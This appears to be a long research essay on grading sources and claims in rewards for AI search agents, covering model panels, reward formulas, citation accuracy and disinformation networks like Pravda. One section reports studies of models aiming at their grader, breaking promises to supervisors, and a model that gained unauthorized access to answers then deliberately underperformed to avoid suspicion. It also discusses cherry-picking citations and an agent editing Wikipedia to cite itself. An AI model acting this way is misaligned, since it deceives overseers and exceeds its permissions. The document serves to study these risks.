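Some judgments the models share may be correct even where they differ from the human list, because the models may have learned facts about a site that the human raters missed. A comparison with the list would count these judgments as errors. Other shared judgments are clearly wrong. Five of the nine models attributed aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, to the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org. Such a specific shared mistake suggests a common source.

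This limits what developers can gain from a panel of models. Suppose each model's ratings have a correlation of r with the human list and of ρ with every other model's ratings. If we treat these as ordinary correlations, the average of k models has a correlation with the list of

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With r = 0.50 and ρ = 0.79, combining nine models gives a correlation of 0.55, and adding more similar models could not raise it above 0.56. If ρ were 0.25, nine models would give a correlation of 0.87.

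*Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* used a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and took the median of their scores. The researchers were suitably cautious, treating this as protection against one model's peculiarities rather than as extra independent evidence.

A panel can help when its members err in opposite directions. Yang and Menczer told their models to rate sites as a Democrat, an independent or a Republican would. In most cases, the average of the three ratings matched the human list better than the Democrat's or the Republican's ratings did. But it was hardly better than the independent's ratings alone, and assigning a role couldn't give a model facts it had never learned.

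### Testing a model on the Admiralty Code

Most of these experiments asked for a single verdict on an outlet or a single choice between items, so they can't show whether a model would assign the Admiralty Code's letter and number independently. A test could use invented reports, each with one file on the source's past accuracy and a separate file of other information about the claim. The reports would cover every combination of past accuracy, from A to E, and support for the claim, from 1 to 5. With eight reports for each of the 25 combinations, the test would have 200 reports.

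The correct letter and number would match in exactly 20 percent of these reports, so a match rate well above that would mean that one grade was influencing the other. A model that copied the letter's position half the time and otherwise graded correctly would produce matching grades in 60 percent of reports. A high match rate in the army's field exercise doesn't necessarily show such influence, because nobody knows how many of those reports deserved matching grades.

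To find out which grade was influencing the other, the researchers could replace a good source's file with a bad one's and keep the claim the same, which should change the letter but not the number. They could then change only the information about the claim, which should affect only the number. Removing the source's file should produce an F, not an E. Small effects might not change the final grade, so it would help to look at the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) does this to measure how source names affect a model's choice between conflicting facts.

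Repeating the test with the names of real publishers would show how much a model relies on its memory of them when that memory conflicts with the file. To measure accuracy, the researchers would also need real reports whose truth became known only after the model's training ended, such as takeover rumors. They could ask the model for a probability alongside each grade and calculate a Brier score.

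There is some reason to expect models to apply the definitions well. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) had 46 models sort 150 artificial interviews with refugees by the need each speaker described, such as food or physical safety. Several models were about as reliable as experienced human coders, especially with structured instructions. (The study came from KoboToolbox, which offers software for this kind of work.) But the models differed in how well they recognized needs that speakers expressed indirectly. Grading sources is similarly difficult because reporters often only hint that their information is second-hand.

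## Building source grades into a reward

Even if raters could grade sources and information perfectly, a developer would still have to turn the grades into a number that a model can learn from. In 2021, the *WebGPT* team had contractors rate how trustworthy each reference was, but the final reward model used none of those ratings.

### What WebGPT did with its trust ratings

The team also simplified the overall verdicts it did use by merging "much better" with "better", so a narrow win counted as much as a large one.

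The team also tried an auxiliary loss, which trains a model on an extra task alongside its main one. The reward model had to predict some of the contractors' other annotations as well as their preferences. A model that learns to spot unsupported claims, for example, might also get better at predicting preferences. The extra task didn't help significantly, but the team still considered the approach promising.

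This is weak evidence against trust ratings. *WebGPT* mentions only "some of the other information", so the trust ratings may not have been part of the test. Contractors also had to complete the annotations on only about 1,600 of the 16,000 comparisons that trained the reward model. Even doubling the number of comparisons improved the model's accuracy only slightly, so extra information about a tenth of them could easily have had an effect too small to notice.

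A bigger problem is that "accuracy" meant predicting which answer a contractor preferred. Suppose contractors often chose an answer because it read well, even though they noticed that it cited an untrustworthy page. A reward model that gave more weight to sources would then predict their choices less accurately, and the experiment couldn't have detected whether it picked the true answer more often.

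The reward model may also have already learned a good deal about sources from the preferences alone. Its input included each answer and its references, with page titles and domain names, so it could learn which sites contractors tended to like.

The experiment is evidence against collecting ratings this way, since the ratings took up contractors' time without making their preferences easier to predict. It didn't test a reward that includes the grades themselves, because the model still output a single score for overall preference.

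### A checklist before the overall preference

The smallest change to WebGPT's procedure would be to make the grading compulsory. The rater would receive two answers with the pages they cite, and would give each important source a letter and each important claim a number before picking the better answer. The reward model would still learn only from the rater's choice between the two answers.

This design lets raters use their judgment in cases that no formula anticipates, and nobody has to decide in advance how to weigh the letter grade for a source against the number grade for a claim. A rater who gives the 52 percent unemployment figure an A5 can reject the answer that repeats it, despite the excellent source.

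But raters can also ignore their own grades. A rater might grade an answer's main source E and still choose the answer because it is clear and friendly. The reward model then receives the same signal as if the rater had thought the source was excellent. A checklist doesn't guarantee better judgment either, since the army's flow diagram of simple questions didn't improve officers' grades.

A developer could test whether the checklist helps raters pick correct answers. Half of the raters, chosen at random, would complete it, and the other half would give only a preference, all on questions with known answers. If both halves pick the correct answer equally often, the checklist isn't worth the time. The developer could also calculate how much a better source grade raises an answer's chance of winning. If it makes no difference, the raters are choosing on other grounds.

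### Grades as items in a rubric

Many recent research agents learn from rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. For *DR Tulu*, an openly released agent, a language model writes a rubric for each question. A judge model then gives the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The score is the weighted sum of these marks divided by the sum of the positive weights.

Source grades would fit easily into such a rubric. Suppose the rubric gives a weight of 3 to answering the question, 1 to reliable sources and 1 to credible claims. One answer covers the question completely but takes an improbable claim from an unreliable site, so it scores 3/5, or 0.6. Another covers only half of the question but has a reliable source and a confirmed claim, so it scores (1.5 + 1 + 1)/5, or 0.7. If the developer raises the first weight from 3 to 8, the badly sourced answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. So even with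 separate items, somebody still has to decide how to combine the grades by choosing the weights.

How specific the criteria are also matters. *DR Tulu* trained the same starting model for 500 steps with different kinds of rubric and compared average scores on four tests of long answers.

| Rubric used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for every question | 54.8 |
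| A rubric for each question, written from a model's memory | 55.6 |
| A rubric for each question, written after a web search | 56.7 |

In a longer run, adding criteria during training, based on differences between the agent's current answers, raised scores by up to 2 more points. These rubrics mostly covered content, so they are only indirect evidence about source grades. Still, the results suggest that an agent may learn less from a criterion such as "uses reliable sources" than from "relies on the trial's published results, not the company's announcement".

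A criterion also has no effect on training if every answer gets the same mark on it. Most of these agents learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a question and each answer's reward counts only relative to the group's average. A source grade can therefore affect training only when answers to the same question rely on sources of different quality. *DR Tulu* removes newly added criteria that don't distinguish between the answers.

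Many agents also get a separate reward for citations. In *DR Tulu*, 60 percent of this reward depends on whether the cited snippets are relevant to the claims and support them, and 40 percent on whether the agent retrieved the snippets it cites. An answer can therefore earn 40 percent of the citation reward by citing retrieved snippets that support none of its claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses the same 60–40 split. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), the rubric makes up 70 percent of the total reward, citations 15 percent, and format, number of searches and length 5 percent each. None of these citation rewards has a term for the quality of the source.

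*DR Tulu* continued one training run with and without its citation reward, and the resulting agents performed about equally well. This suggests that a small extra term may change little when a detailed rubric already determines most of the reward, though it doesn't show whether source grades would help.

The team did assess something closer to source quality in a test of 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. One criterion was whether the cited statements contained the kind of evidence the question asked for, such as laboratory tests on cells from patients. They used this criterion to evaluate agents, not to train them.

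A developer can also stop good marks on one criterion from making up for failure on another. The reward in *Chaining the Evidence* gives 0.7 for a correct final answer and up to 0.3 more for well-cited steps, but a wrong answer gets nothing, however good its citations. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 24.8 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, compared with 18.9 when only correctness was rewarded. On GAIA, a more general test of AI assistants, it scored 56.3 compared with 51.1. For medical questions, *MedAgent-R1* (2026) similarly gives answers that are faithful to their evidence much higher rewards than unfaithful ones, even when both are correct. A reward could likewise treat an E source as a failure that nothing else makes up for.

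### Three ways to combine two grades

Suppose a developer converts both Admiralty grades to a scale from 0 to 1, with A and 1 worth 1.0, B and 2 worth 0.75, and so on down to 0 for E and 5. Answer X, graded A4, makes a doubtful claim from an excellent source. Answer Y, graded C2, makes a probable claim from a fairly reliable source. Answer Z also uses a fairly reliable source, but independent sources confirm its claim, so it is graded C1.

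| Answer | Source | Claim | Average | Product | Lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging the two grades gives X and Y the same score, although a reader should be much more careful with X's claim. It also rewards an improvement in either grade equally, so the model will learn to improve whichever is easier. Finding a more prestigious page that repeats a claim is usually easier than finding independent evidence for it, so averaging may teach a model to collect impressive citations for doubtful claims.

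Multiplying the grades gives a larger reward for improving the weaker one. Raising Y's source grade by 0.1 adds 0.075 to its score, while raising its claim grade by 0.1 adds only 0.05. X's source grade is already perfect, so the model can improve X only by finding a better-supported claim. But multiplication also exaggerates any influence of one grade on the other. If a rater gives a claim 0.5 only because its source got 0.5, the same doubt counts twice and the product is 0.25.

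Taking the lower grade rewards a model only for improving the weaker of the two grades. Y and Z tie at 0.5, so a model with a C source has no reason to look for confirmation of a claim that is already probable. But the rule is easy to understand, and a prestigious source cannot earn a bad claim a high reward. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) used a rule of this kind to label documents in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. They graded each document's relevance to the question, lowered the grade if the document was old, and then took the lower of that grade and the source's reliability.

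With only X and Y in a group, multiplying the grades would have the same effect on training as taking the lower one. The usual form of GRPO divides the differences between rewards by their spread, so a gap of 0.125 has the same effect as a gap of 0.25. The two rules lead to different training only in larger groups that include answers like Z.

Both rules score an E1 as zero, even though its claim is confirmed and usable. The model could instead cite the sources that confirm the claim, so the zero is less harsh than it seems. The developer should then grade the claim's best independent source, not the unreliable site where the model first found it.

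A weighted average would also break the tie. Samet's captains gave the number about twice the influence of the letter, and with those weights X scores 0.5 and Y scores 0.67. But these weights copy the captains' habits, which may not be good.

### Sources that nobody can judge

None of these rules has an obvious value for an F. Sco​ring it 0 treats a new site the same as one known to publish lies. If the grades are multiplied, the warning about bicycle helmets would still score 0 after a testing laboratory had confirmed it. A model trained this way would learn to avoid new publishers.

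Giving an unknown site a middle value of 0.5 has the opposite fault, because the model would score higher by citing a site with no record than one with a poor record, which gets 0.25. Leaving out the letter and using only the number can be worse. Y's average would rise from 0.625 to 0.75 if its fairly reliable source became unknown.

A better starting value would come from checking a random sample of the unknown sites that the model cites. Suppose 40 percent of their reports prove correct. The developer could start every unknown site at 0.4 and adjust the grade as its own record grows, using the formula

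(2 + number of correct reports) / (5 + number of checked reports)

This counts the starting value as five earlier reports, two of them correct. A site with five correct reports out of five rises to 0.7, and one with twenty out of twenty rises to 0.88. A site with five wrong reports out of five falls to 0.2. The developer would have to repeat the sampling from time to time, because training changes which sites the model cites.

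A good new site still starts at a disadvantage, but the rater can reduce that disadvantage by looking up the publisher. An established laboratory that opened a website last week isn't an unknown source. The reward can also give credit for disclosing a source's limits. An answer that describes the helmet warning as an untested report from an anonymous site has used its source properly, whatever the site's grade.

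The number 6 needs similar treatment. The rater could start from how often comparable claims turn out to be true, and the answer could include a note that no other source has reported this one.

### A fixed table of site ratings

Looking up a site's stored rating by domain name takes much less work than judging the site each time. The ratings are perfectly consistent, but only because the table leaves out any disagreement among the people who compiled it. A table also gives a newspaper the same rating on every topic and has no entry for brand-new sites.

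Researchers have tested such ratings mainly by showing them to models, rather than by rewarding models for citing highly rated sites. Pan and colleagues trained models to use labels that rated each document's credibility as high, medium or low. In one test, the models answered news quiz questions from a mixture of real and fake articles. Mistral-7B, a small, old model, scored 0.20 without labels, 0.32 with them, and 0.61 after training. But labels alone lowered the larger LLaMA-2-70B's score from 0.43 to 0.28.

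The labels in that test were unusually accurate, because the researchers had made the fake articles themselves and could label them all "low". The training labels measured how relevant a document was to the question, not how reliable its source was, so the models had learned to follow labels and would presumably follow wrong ones too.

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested what happens when source labels are wrong. They gave fact-checking models claims with evidence from sources labeled high, medium, low or unknown in trust. The labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check, from a manual list of about 150 sites, and from rules based on domain endings. They then swapped the high and low labels without changing the evidence or the sources' names.

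The models became less confident and asked for more evidence when trust fell, as intended. But the swap also changed verdicts, including 10.5 percent of Qwen3-8B's confident ones. After reinforcement learning with a reward that didn't include trust, the figure rose to 15.0 percent. In the training data, every claim with a low-trust source was false, which may have taught the model to use the label as a shortcut.

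Su and colleagues want the verdict to depend only on the evidence, and the label to affect only confidence and the search for more evidence. That is stricter than Bayes' rule, under which a source's record can turn "supported" into "not enough evidence". All of the increase after training came from switches to or from "not enough evidence", which the researchers accept some systems could allow. Switches between "supported" and "refuted" are much harder to defend. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, about three-quarters of these occurred when the swap lowered the label of every trusted source at once, which gave the model no reason to believe the opposite of what the sources reported.

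Rewarding the smaller model for responding properly to trust didn't reduce the changed verdicts. Training it on both versions of each claim, with the same correct verdict, lowered the share of changed verdicts from 8.9 to 7.8 percent, but this had no detectable effect on the larger model. A developer with a table of ratings might do better to require the model to find independent confirmation or express doubt when a source's rating is low, and to give no reward for a high rating alone.

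### The estimated probability of each claim

A reward could instead be based on an estimate of how likely each claim is to be true. The rater provides the claim's probability before the source reported it, and the rates at which the source would report such a claim if it were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule combines these three numbers into the estimate.

The claim grades of X and Y, 0.25 and 0.75, can serve as prior probabilities. If X's excellent source is 8 times as likely to report a true claim as a false one, and the ratio for Y's source is 2, then X's claim is 73 percent probable and Y's is 86 percent probable. If the ratio for X's source is above 18, X's claim becomes the more probable one. None of the three simpler rules can represent this difference, because a source grade of 1.0 doesn't indicate whether the ratio is 8 or 30.

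The developer then has to turn the probabilities into a reward. Averaging them would favor answers that make only safe claims. An answer with one obvious claim at 0.99 would beat an answer with five useful claims, each at 0.85, so the reward would also need a term for usefulness.

A Brier score would reward the model for expressing the right amount of confidence. If a claim has an estimated probability of 0.6 and the answer gives it 90 percent confidence, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. At 60 percent confidence, the expected penalty falls to 0.24. The model can therefore report a doubtful claim without losing much, as long as it expresses the doubt.

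This design needs the most information, including false-report rates, which few people have measured. If the rater's estimates are wrong, the model will learn to be confidently wrong about the same things. A developer could start with claims that will soon be confirmed or refuted, such as takeover rumors, and compare the estimates with the outcomes before using them for anything else.

### The closest published reward

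Most rewards for search agents don't measure how reliable sources are, even when their names suggest that they do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists rewards for matching the correct answer, trying again and making extra searches. It also lists an "evidence quality reward", which measures how well a model can reach the known answer from the evidence the agent collected. *SOAR* (2026) has a source-consistency reward, which checks whether the source an agent declares matches the evidence it used.

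*STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces each supported citation to the search step that first found the document and gives that step extra credit. This improved scores on three search tests by 2.0, 5.5 and 3.0 points compared with ordinary GRPO. STAMP rewards finding support, but a developer with source grades could use the same method to reward the search that revealed who owned a website.

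Zhao and colleagues, who audited the search assistant Yuanbao, came closest to using both kinds of grade. Their judge makes up to six checks in order and stops at the first failure, which determines the reward.

| First failure | Reward |
|---|---|
| The main claim has no relevant citation | 0 |
| Only one cited source supports it | 0.17 |
| Several sources support it, but they lack independent origins | 0.33 |
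| The answer misses a conflict between sources | 0.50 |
| It overstates or understates an agreement, or doesn't attribute a disagreement to the sources involved | 0.67 |
| It weighs conflicting sources badly | 0.83 |
| None | 1.00 |

The last check covers the sources' authority, recency and internal consistency. It resembles the letter grade, while the checks on independence and conflict resemble the number. But the judge considers authority only when the sources disagree. An answer that cites two disreputable sites can earn the full reward if the sites agree and their origins are independent. An answer that cites only the national statistics office for a figure nobody else collects can't get more than 0.17.

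Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward alone. They kept the retrieved pages fixed, so the model could learn to use sources better but not to find better ones. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then applied the same checks to 512 answers from before and after training. The average reward rose from 0.31 to 0.53. Answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20, and answers that passed every check rose from 25 to 50. But failures on independent origins rose from 123 to 172, probably because many answers that used to fail an earlier check now reached that one.

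These results measure how well the answers used their evidence, not whether the answers were true. No published reward appears to combine a reliability grade for the source with a separate credibility grade for the claim.

### Whether separate grades are worth the cost

Grading sources adds 20 minutes to each comparison of two answers if each answer relies on five pages and looking up a page's publisher takes two minutes. For a set of comparisons the size of WebGPT's, that comes to about 7,200 hours of work.

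Nobody has shown that the extra work improves results. Neither WebGPT's auxiliary task nor Su and colleagues' trust-based reward brought a significant gain. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed the trustworthiness of documents before rewriting its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. None of these experiments compared two separate grades with a single one, so they don't show that separate grades are useless. But a developer with a limited budget could reasonably spend it on more comparisons or better rubrics instead.

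Grading costs less than it first appears. The letter describes the source, not the claim, so a developer can reuse it whenever another answer cites the same publisher on the same topic. Only the number needs new work each time. AI raters can also do much of the grading, and they needn't be the most expensive ones. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that a cheap model's judgments worked much better as a reward than word overlap with the correct answer. The small judge that Zhao and colleagues trained chose the correct label 84 percent of the time on their test. A much larger model reached 87 percent but wrote more than six times as much text per judgment.

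Separate grades also make disagreements easier to resolve. Suppose two raters prefer different answers about the maternity ward. If they record only their preferences, the developer learns that they disagree and little else. If both give the newspaper a B but one gives the claim a 2 and the other a 5, the developer can ask what the second rater found, perhaps a denial from the hospital board that the first rater missed.

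Developers can find an AI rater's mistakes in the same way. Zhao and colleagues scored each of their judge's checks separately, which revealed a weakness that one overall accuracy figure would have hidden. Training had made the judge almost perfect at recognizing whether an answer attributed a disagreement to the right sources, but it was still weakest at judging whether an answer overstated an agreement.

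Separate grades are also easier to correct later than preferences. If a website turns out to have invented its stories, a developer who stored grades can change the site's letter grade and recalculate every reward that depended on it. With only preferences stored, the developer would have to find all the comparisons in which an answer cited the site and pay raters to judge them again.

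## How source grades can be gamed, and what makes it harder

When source grades affect a model's reward, both the model and the publishers it cites can gain from wrong grades. Training pushes the model toward citations that score well, whether or not they are good evidence. Publishers who want AI models to repeat their claims can make their pages look more trustworthy than they are. They control what their pages say but have to guess how a developer will grade them, while the model gets feedback on its answers but usually has to choose among existing pages.

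### References chosen to convince a rater

*WebGPT* warns that its rating procedure gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that contractors would find convincing, even if those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole. It describes the model's habit of accepting the assumptions behind a question as an early sign of this. When asked why a treatment works, for example, such a model may look only for pages that explain the effect and miss those that deny it. According to the paper, the problem is likely to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

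Grading each source doesn't stop a model from citing only the studies that favor its claim. Suppose a food supplement does nothing, and 20 sound trials have tested it. If each trial has a 5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one does. A model that cites only a trial showing a benefit can get an A for the journal and full marks for support. With 60 trials, the chance rises to 95 percent, so a more thorough search gives the model more to choose from. The number grade would reveal the problem only if the grader found the other trials.

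The WebGPT team also imagined a model that could fill in web forms, and so could edit a Wikipedia article and then cite it as evidence. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, a model might do it by chance, and if the answer scored well, reinforcement learning would probably make the model do it again. A grader who looked up the source would find Wikipedia's track record, not the model's. The team considered the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. Many current agents can do much more.

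### Evidence that training can make a model aim at its grader

A model can learn to cherry-pick without knowing anything about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also act on what they believe the grader rewards. They used versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

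Both copies then worked on coding tasks that made them choose between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged cheating on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

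None of these tasks involved judging web sources, and a model with safety training might behave better. But a search agent with the same habit would cite a page because it expected the grader to approve. More varied training questions might not remove the habit. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts the grader gets the same reward as one that does what its developers intended, so training doesn't penalize it. The two models' behavior differs only when the grader is wrong or absent.

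Such a model may also be hard to catch. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A developer who looked only for implausibly good scores would have missed it.

### Citations that don't support their claims

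Research agents already produce many citations that would satisfy a careless grader. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, 11 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For those 11, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims that cited them.

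Raising the limit on an agent's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a grader who checked only those two things would have missed the decline.

The scoring was strict. An AI judge decided whether a page supported a claim, and any uncertain case counted as unsupported. A citation at the end of a passage applied to all the uncited sentences before it. Each cited page also had to support the claim alone, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail twice. Agents scored higher on other measurements. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on one test ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to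 94 percent for Claude with search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a study of Google's AI Overviews in which the cited sources failed to support about one in nine claims.

These failures may be gaming, learned from training that rewarded whatever was easiest to check, but they may also occur because reporting a page accurately is harder than finding a relevant one. *ReportBench* (2025) suggests that a system's design matters a great deal. Cited statements matched their sources 79 percent of the time in reports from OpenAI's Deep Research, but only 31 percent in those from o3, the model behind it.

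Which agent scores best also depends on the measure. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Google's agent averaged 111 effective citations per report, far more than any other agent, but its citations were notably less accurate than Perplexity's. A reward that counted good citations without subtracting bad ones would have favored Google's agent.

### Publishers who write for AI readers

Companies now sell help getting pages into AI answers, called generative engine optimization. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 such companies and estimates the market at about $1 billion in 2025. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites research showing that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in an answer. A grader can't simply mark down pages with these features, because good pages have them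 too.

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), it had more than 190 sites when a French government agency exposed it in February 2024, and it published over 3.6 million articles that year. Researchers suspect that it writes mainly for AI models, since it seems to aim for volume rather than human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 34 percent of responses, debunked them in 48 percent and given no answer in 18 percent (Techdirt, *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*).

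In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed that estimate. They criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims that the chatbots flagged as disinformation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, five of them from NewsGuard, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site.

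All 34 answers that cited the network responded to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones that matched details found only in Pravda's stories. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite such sites on topics where reputable sources have published little, known as data voids. The researchers found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models. Their study was small, though, and used only English questions and answers from a single day.

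Both explanations may be partly right. A newly invented claim has no reputable coverage, so whoever invents it also creates a data void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose. More recently, in April 2026, DFRLab, a disinformation research group, reported finding the network's articles in Common Crawl, a popular web archive used for training data, along with early signs that models had absorbed them.

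Estimates from 2026 vary just as much, largely because researchers asked different questions and counted different things. In NPR's test with NewsGuard, six chatbots answered 30 questions about recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, and debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. Miller and his colleagues at the think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian organization that calls itself the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6 percent served the organization's purpose, and another 30.9 percent discussed its claims without warning readers about the source.

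The highest figures come from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), for which GDI deliberately chose topics with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70 percent of its answers, and Mistral Large in 71 percent. But these figures include answers that named the source and added a warning. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in about 20 percent of all its answers, and Mistral Large in about 34 percent. A developer who tests a model only on well-covered news will therefore miss the questions on which it does worst.

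Some signs of manipulation are weak. Miller reports that 98 percent of the Russian organization's audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, but ordinary publishers use similar settings. For example, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) has a setting that lets search engines quote any amount of its text. Counting citations of state media can also mislead. FDD (2026) found state-aligned propaganda in 57 percent of AI answers, but its definition included Al Jazeera, which many readers would put in a different category from Pravda.

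### What inflates each grade

A deceiver can earn a good letter grade by publishing trivial truths, the trick Tucker describes in *From Unreliable Sources*. The formula for scoring unknown sites starts each site with two correct reports out of five, so a site that publishes 95 trivial truths rises to 97/100, or 0.97. One important falsehood then lowers its score only to 97/101, or 0.96.

Impersonating a well-graded source is faster than earning a good grade. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI said it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. A reward that gave credit for any warning would have credited this one, so a grader should check whether the warning comes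 early enough to change what a reader believes.

Retelling can also hide a claim's origin. The Cipher Brief describes Russian operations in which a fake witness tells a story, minor blogs and Telegram channels spread it, and careless Western outlets repeat it without saying where it came from. The grader then rates the Western outlet instead of the original source. A Wikipedia citation can also make a source look more reputable. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles cited the network's sites, which is close to the edit that the WebGPT team imagined.

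A site with a bad letter grade can also raise its score by starting again under a new name, because the formula scores a new site higher than one with a record of false reports. The Pravda network keeps adding domains, according to Techdirt.

A claim gets a 1 only if independent sources agree, so a deceiver has to invent some. Miller found 437 different links to the Russian organization's content across a group of sites that supported one another. Tucker says analysts sometimes judge a source's reliability by whether it agrees with other sources, which he considers a fallacy. If they do, a group of false sources can raise one another's letter grades as well as the claim's number grade. Small contradictions between accounts usually suggest independence, but Tucker notes that a deceiver can add those too.

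A claim can get a 2 just by fitting what the grader already knows, so a deceiver can read the same background material and write a story that fits it. Rich detail makes the story more convincing, as it did for Curveball. According to Tucker, this is because people rightly trust a detailed account when several independent witnesses agree on it, then carry that trust over to a detailed account from one person.

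These methods differ in what they cost the deceiver.

| Method | Grade it raises | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing trivial truths | Letter | Many accurate reports, and possibly the site's good name when readers discover the lie |
| Impersonating a trusted outlet | Letter | Little, but the outlet can deny the story |
| Getting a trusted outlet to repeat the claim | Letter | Patience and luck, because an editor may reject it |
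| Opening a new site | Letter, from E to F | A domain name and some new pages |
| Inventing agreement | Number, up to 1 | Little, since AI can reword one story many times |
| Writing plausible content | Number, up to 2 | Very little, but the lie has to stay close to what people already believe |

Publishing trivial truths is the only method that requires a deceiver to supply accurate information, and AI has made even that easier. Inventing agreement between sources is probably the most effective method for the effort, because it takes little work and can make even a surprising claim look confirmed. A developer who can make only a few careful checks should therefore use them to find out whether the sources behind a grade of 1 are really independent.

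### Keeping records by topic and importance

Keeping separate records for different kinds of information, an idea from intelligence work, stops a site from using accurate football scores to gain trust on vaccines. Weighting reports by importance also makes trivial truths less useful. If a trivial report counts for a hundredth of an important one, the site's score after 95 trivial truths is (2 + 0.95) / (5 + 0.95), or about 0.50, compared with 0.97 without the weighting.

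Weighting claims by importance won't by itself stop a publisher with a language model from gaming its grade. A site can reach 0.8 with ten important truths or 1,000 trivial ones. The Pravda network has published up to 23,000 articles in a day, according to Pulse-Z, and at that rate 1,000 articles take about an hour. Keeping a separate record for important claims would be safer, because trivial ones couldn't improve it.

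However, few sites make many important claims that anyone can check, and a site that gets three out of three right rises only to 0.63. Intelligence agencies have the same problem when a source has made too few reports of similar significance for the success rate to be meaningful. The developer also has to decide which claims are important before knowing which ones somebody will exploit. No published reward for search agents seems to keep records this way, so the effect of doing so on training is unknown.

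Separate records don't stop a site from changing its name. If a developer regularly checks a sample of unknown sites, a flood of deceptive ones will lower the starting score for every new site. This protects the reward, but it also penalizes honest new sites.

### Tracing claims instead of blocking sites

The easiest defense is a list of banned sites. TildeOpen's developers used such lists to keep the Pravda network out of their model's training data. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude's web searches. Without the list, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it they appeared in one. But the list made no clear difference to whether Claude agreed with the claims. It agreed in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other, and the sample was too small to draw a conclusion from that gap. Claims can still reach a model through unlisted sites,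 and blocking false pages doesn't supply accurate ones.

Historians and intelligence analysts would trace the claim itself to its origin, and AI models can sometimes do this too. When GDI asked Claude whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude replied that every report it found came from Russian state media quoting the Russian Defense Ministry, and that it found no independent confirmation. In NPR's test, ChatGPT similarly pointed out that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

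AI models don't handle doubtful claims reliably. GDI asked Mistral the same question about the village of Volnoye eight times and got four kinds of answer, ranging from a plain statement that Russia had taken the village to a denial that there was any evidence of it. Claude flagged or contradicted the doubtful claim in 60 percent of the answers where it repeated one, and Mistral in only 20 percent. Rewarding models for tracing claims might improve those figures, but GDI didn't train the models, so its results can't show whether it would.

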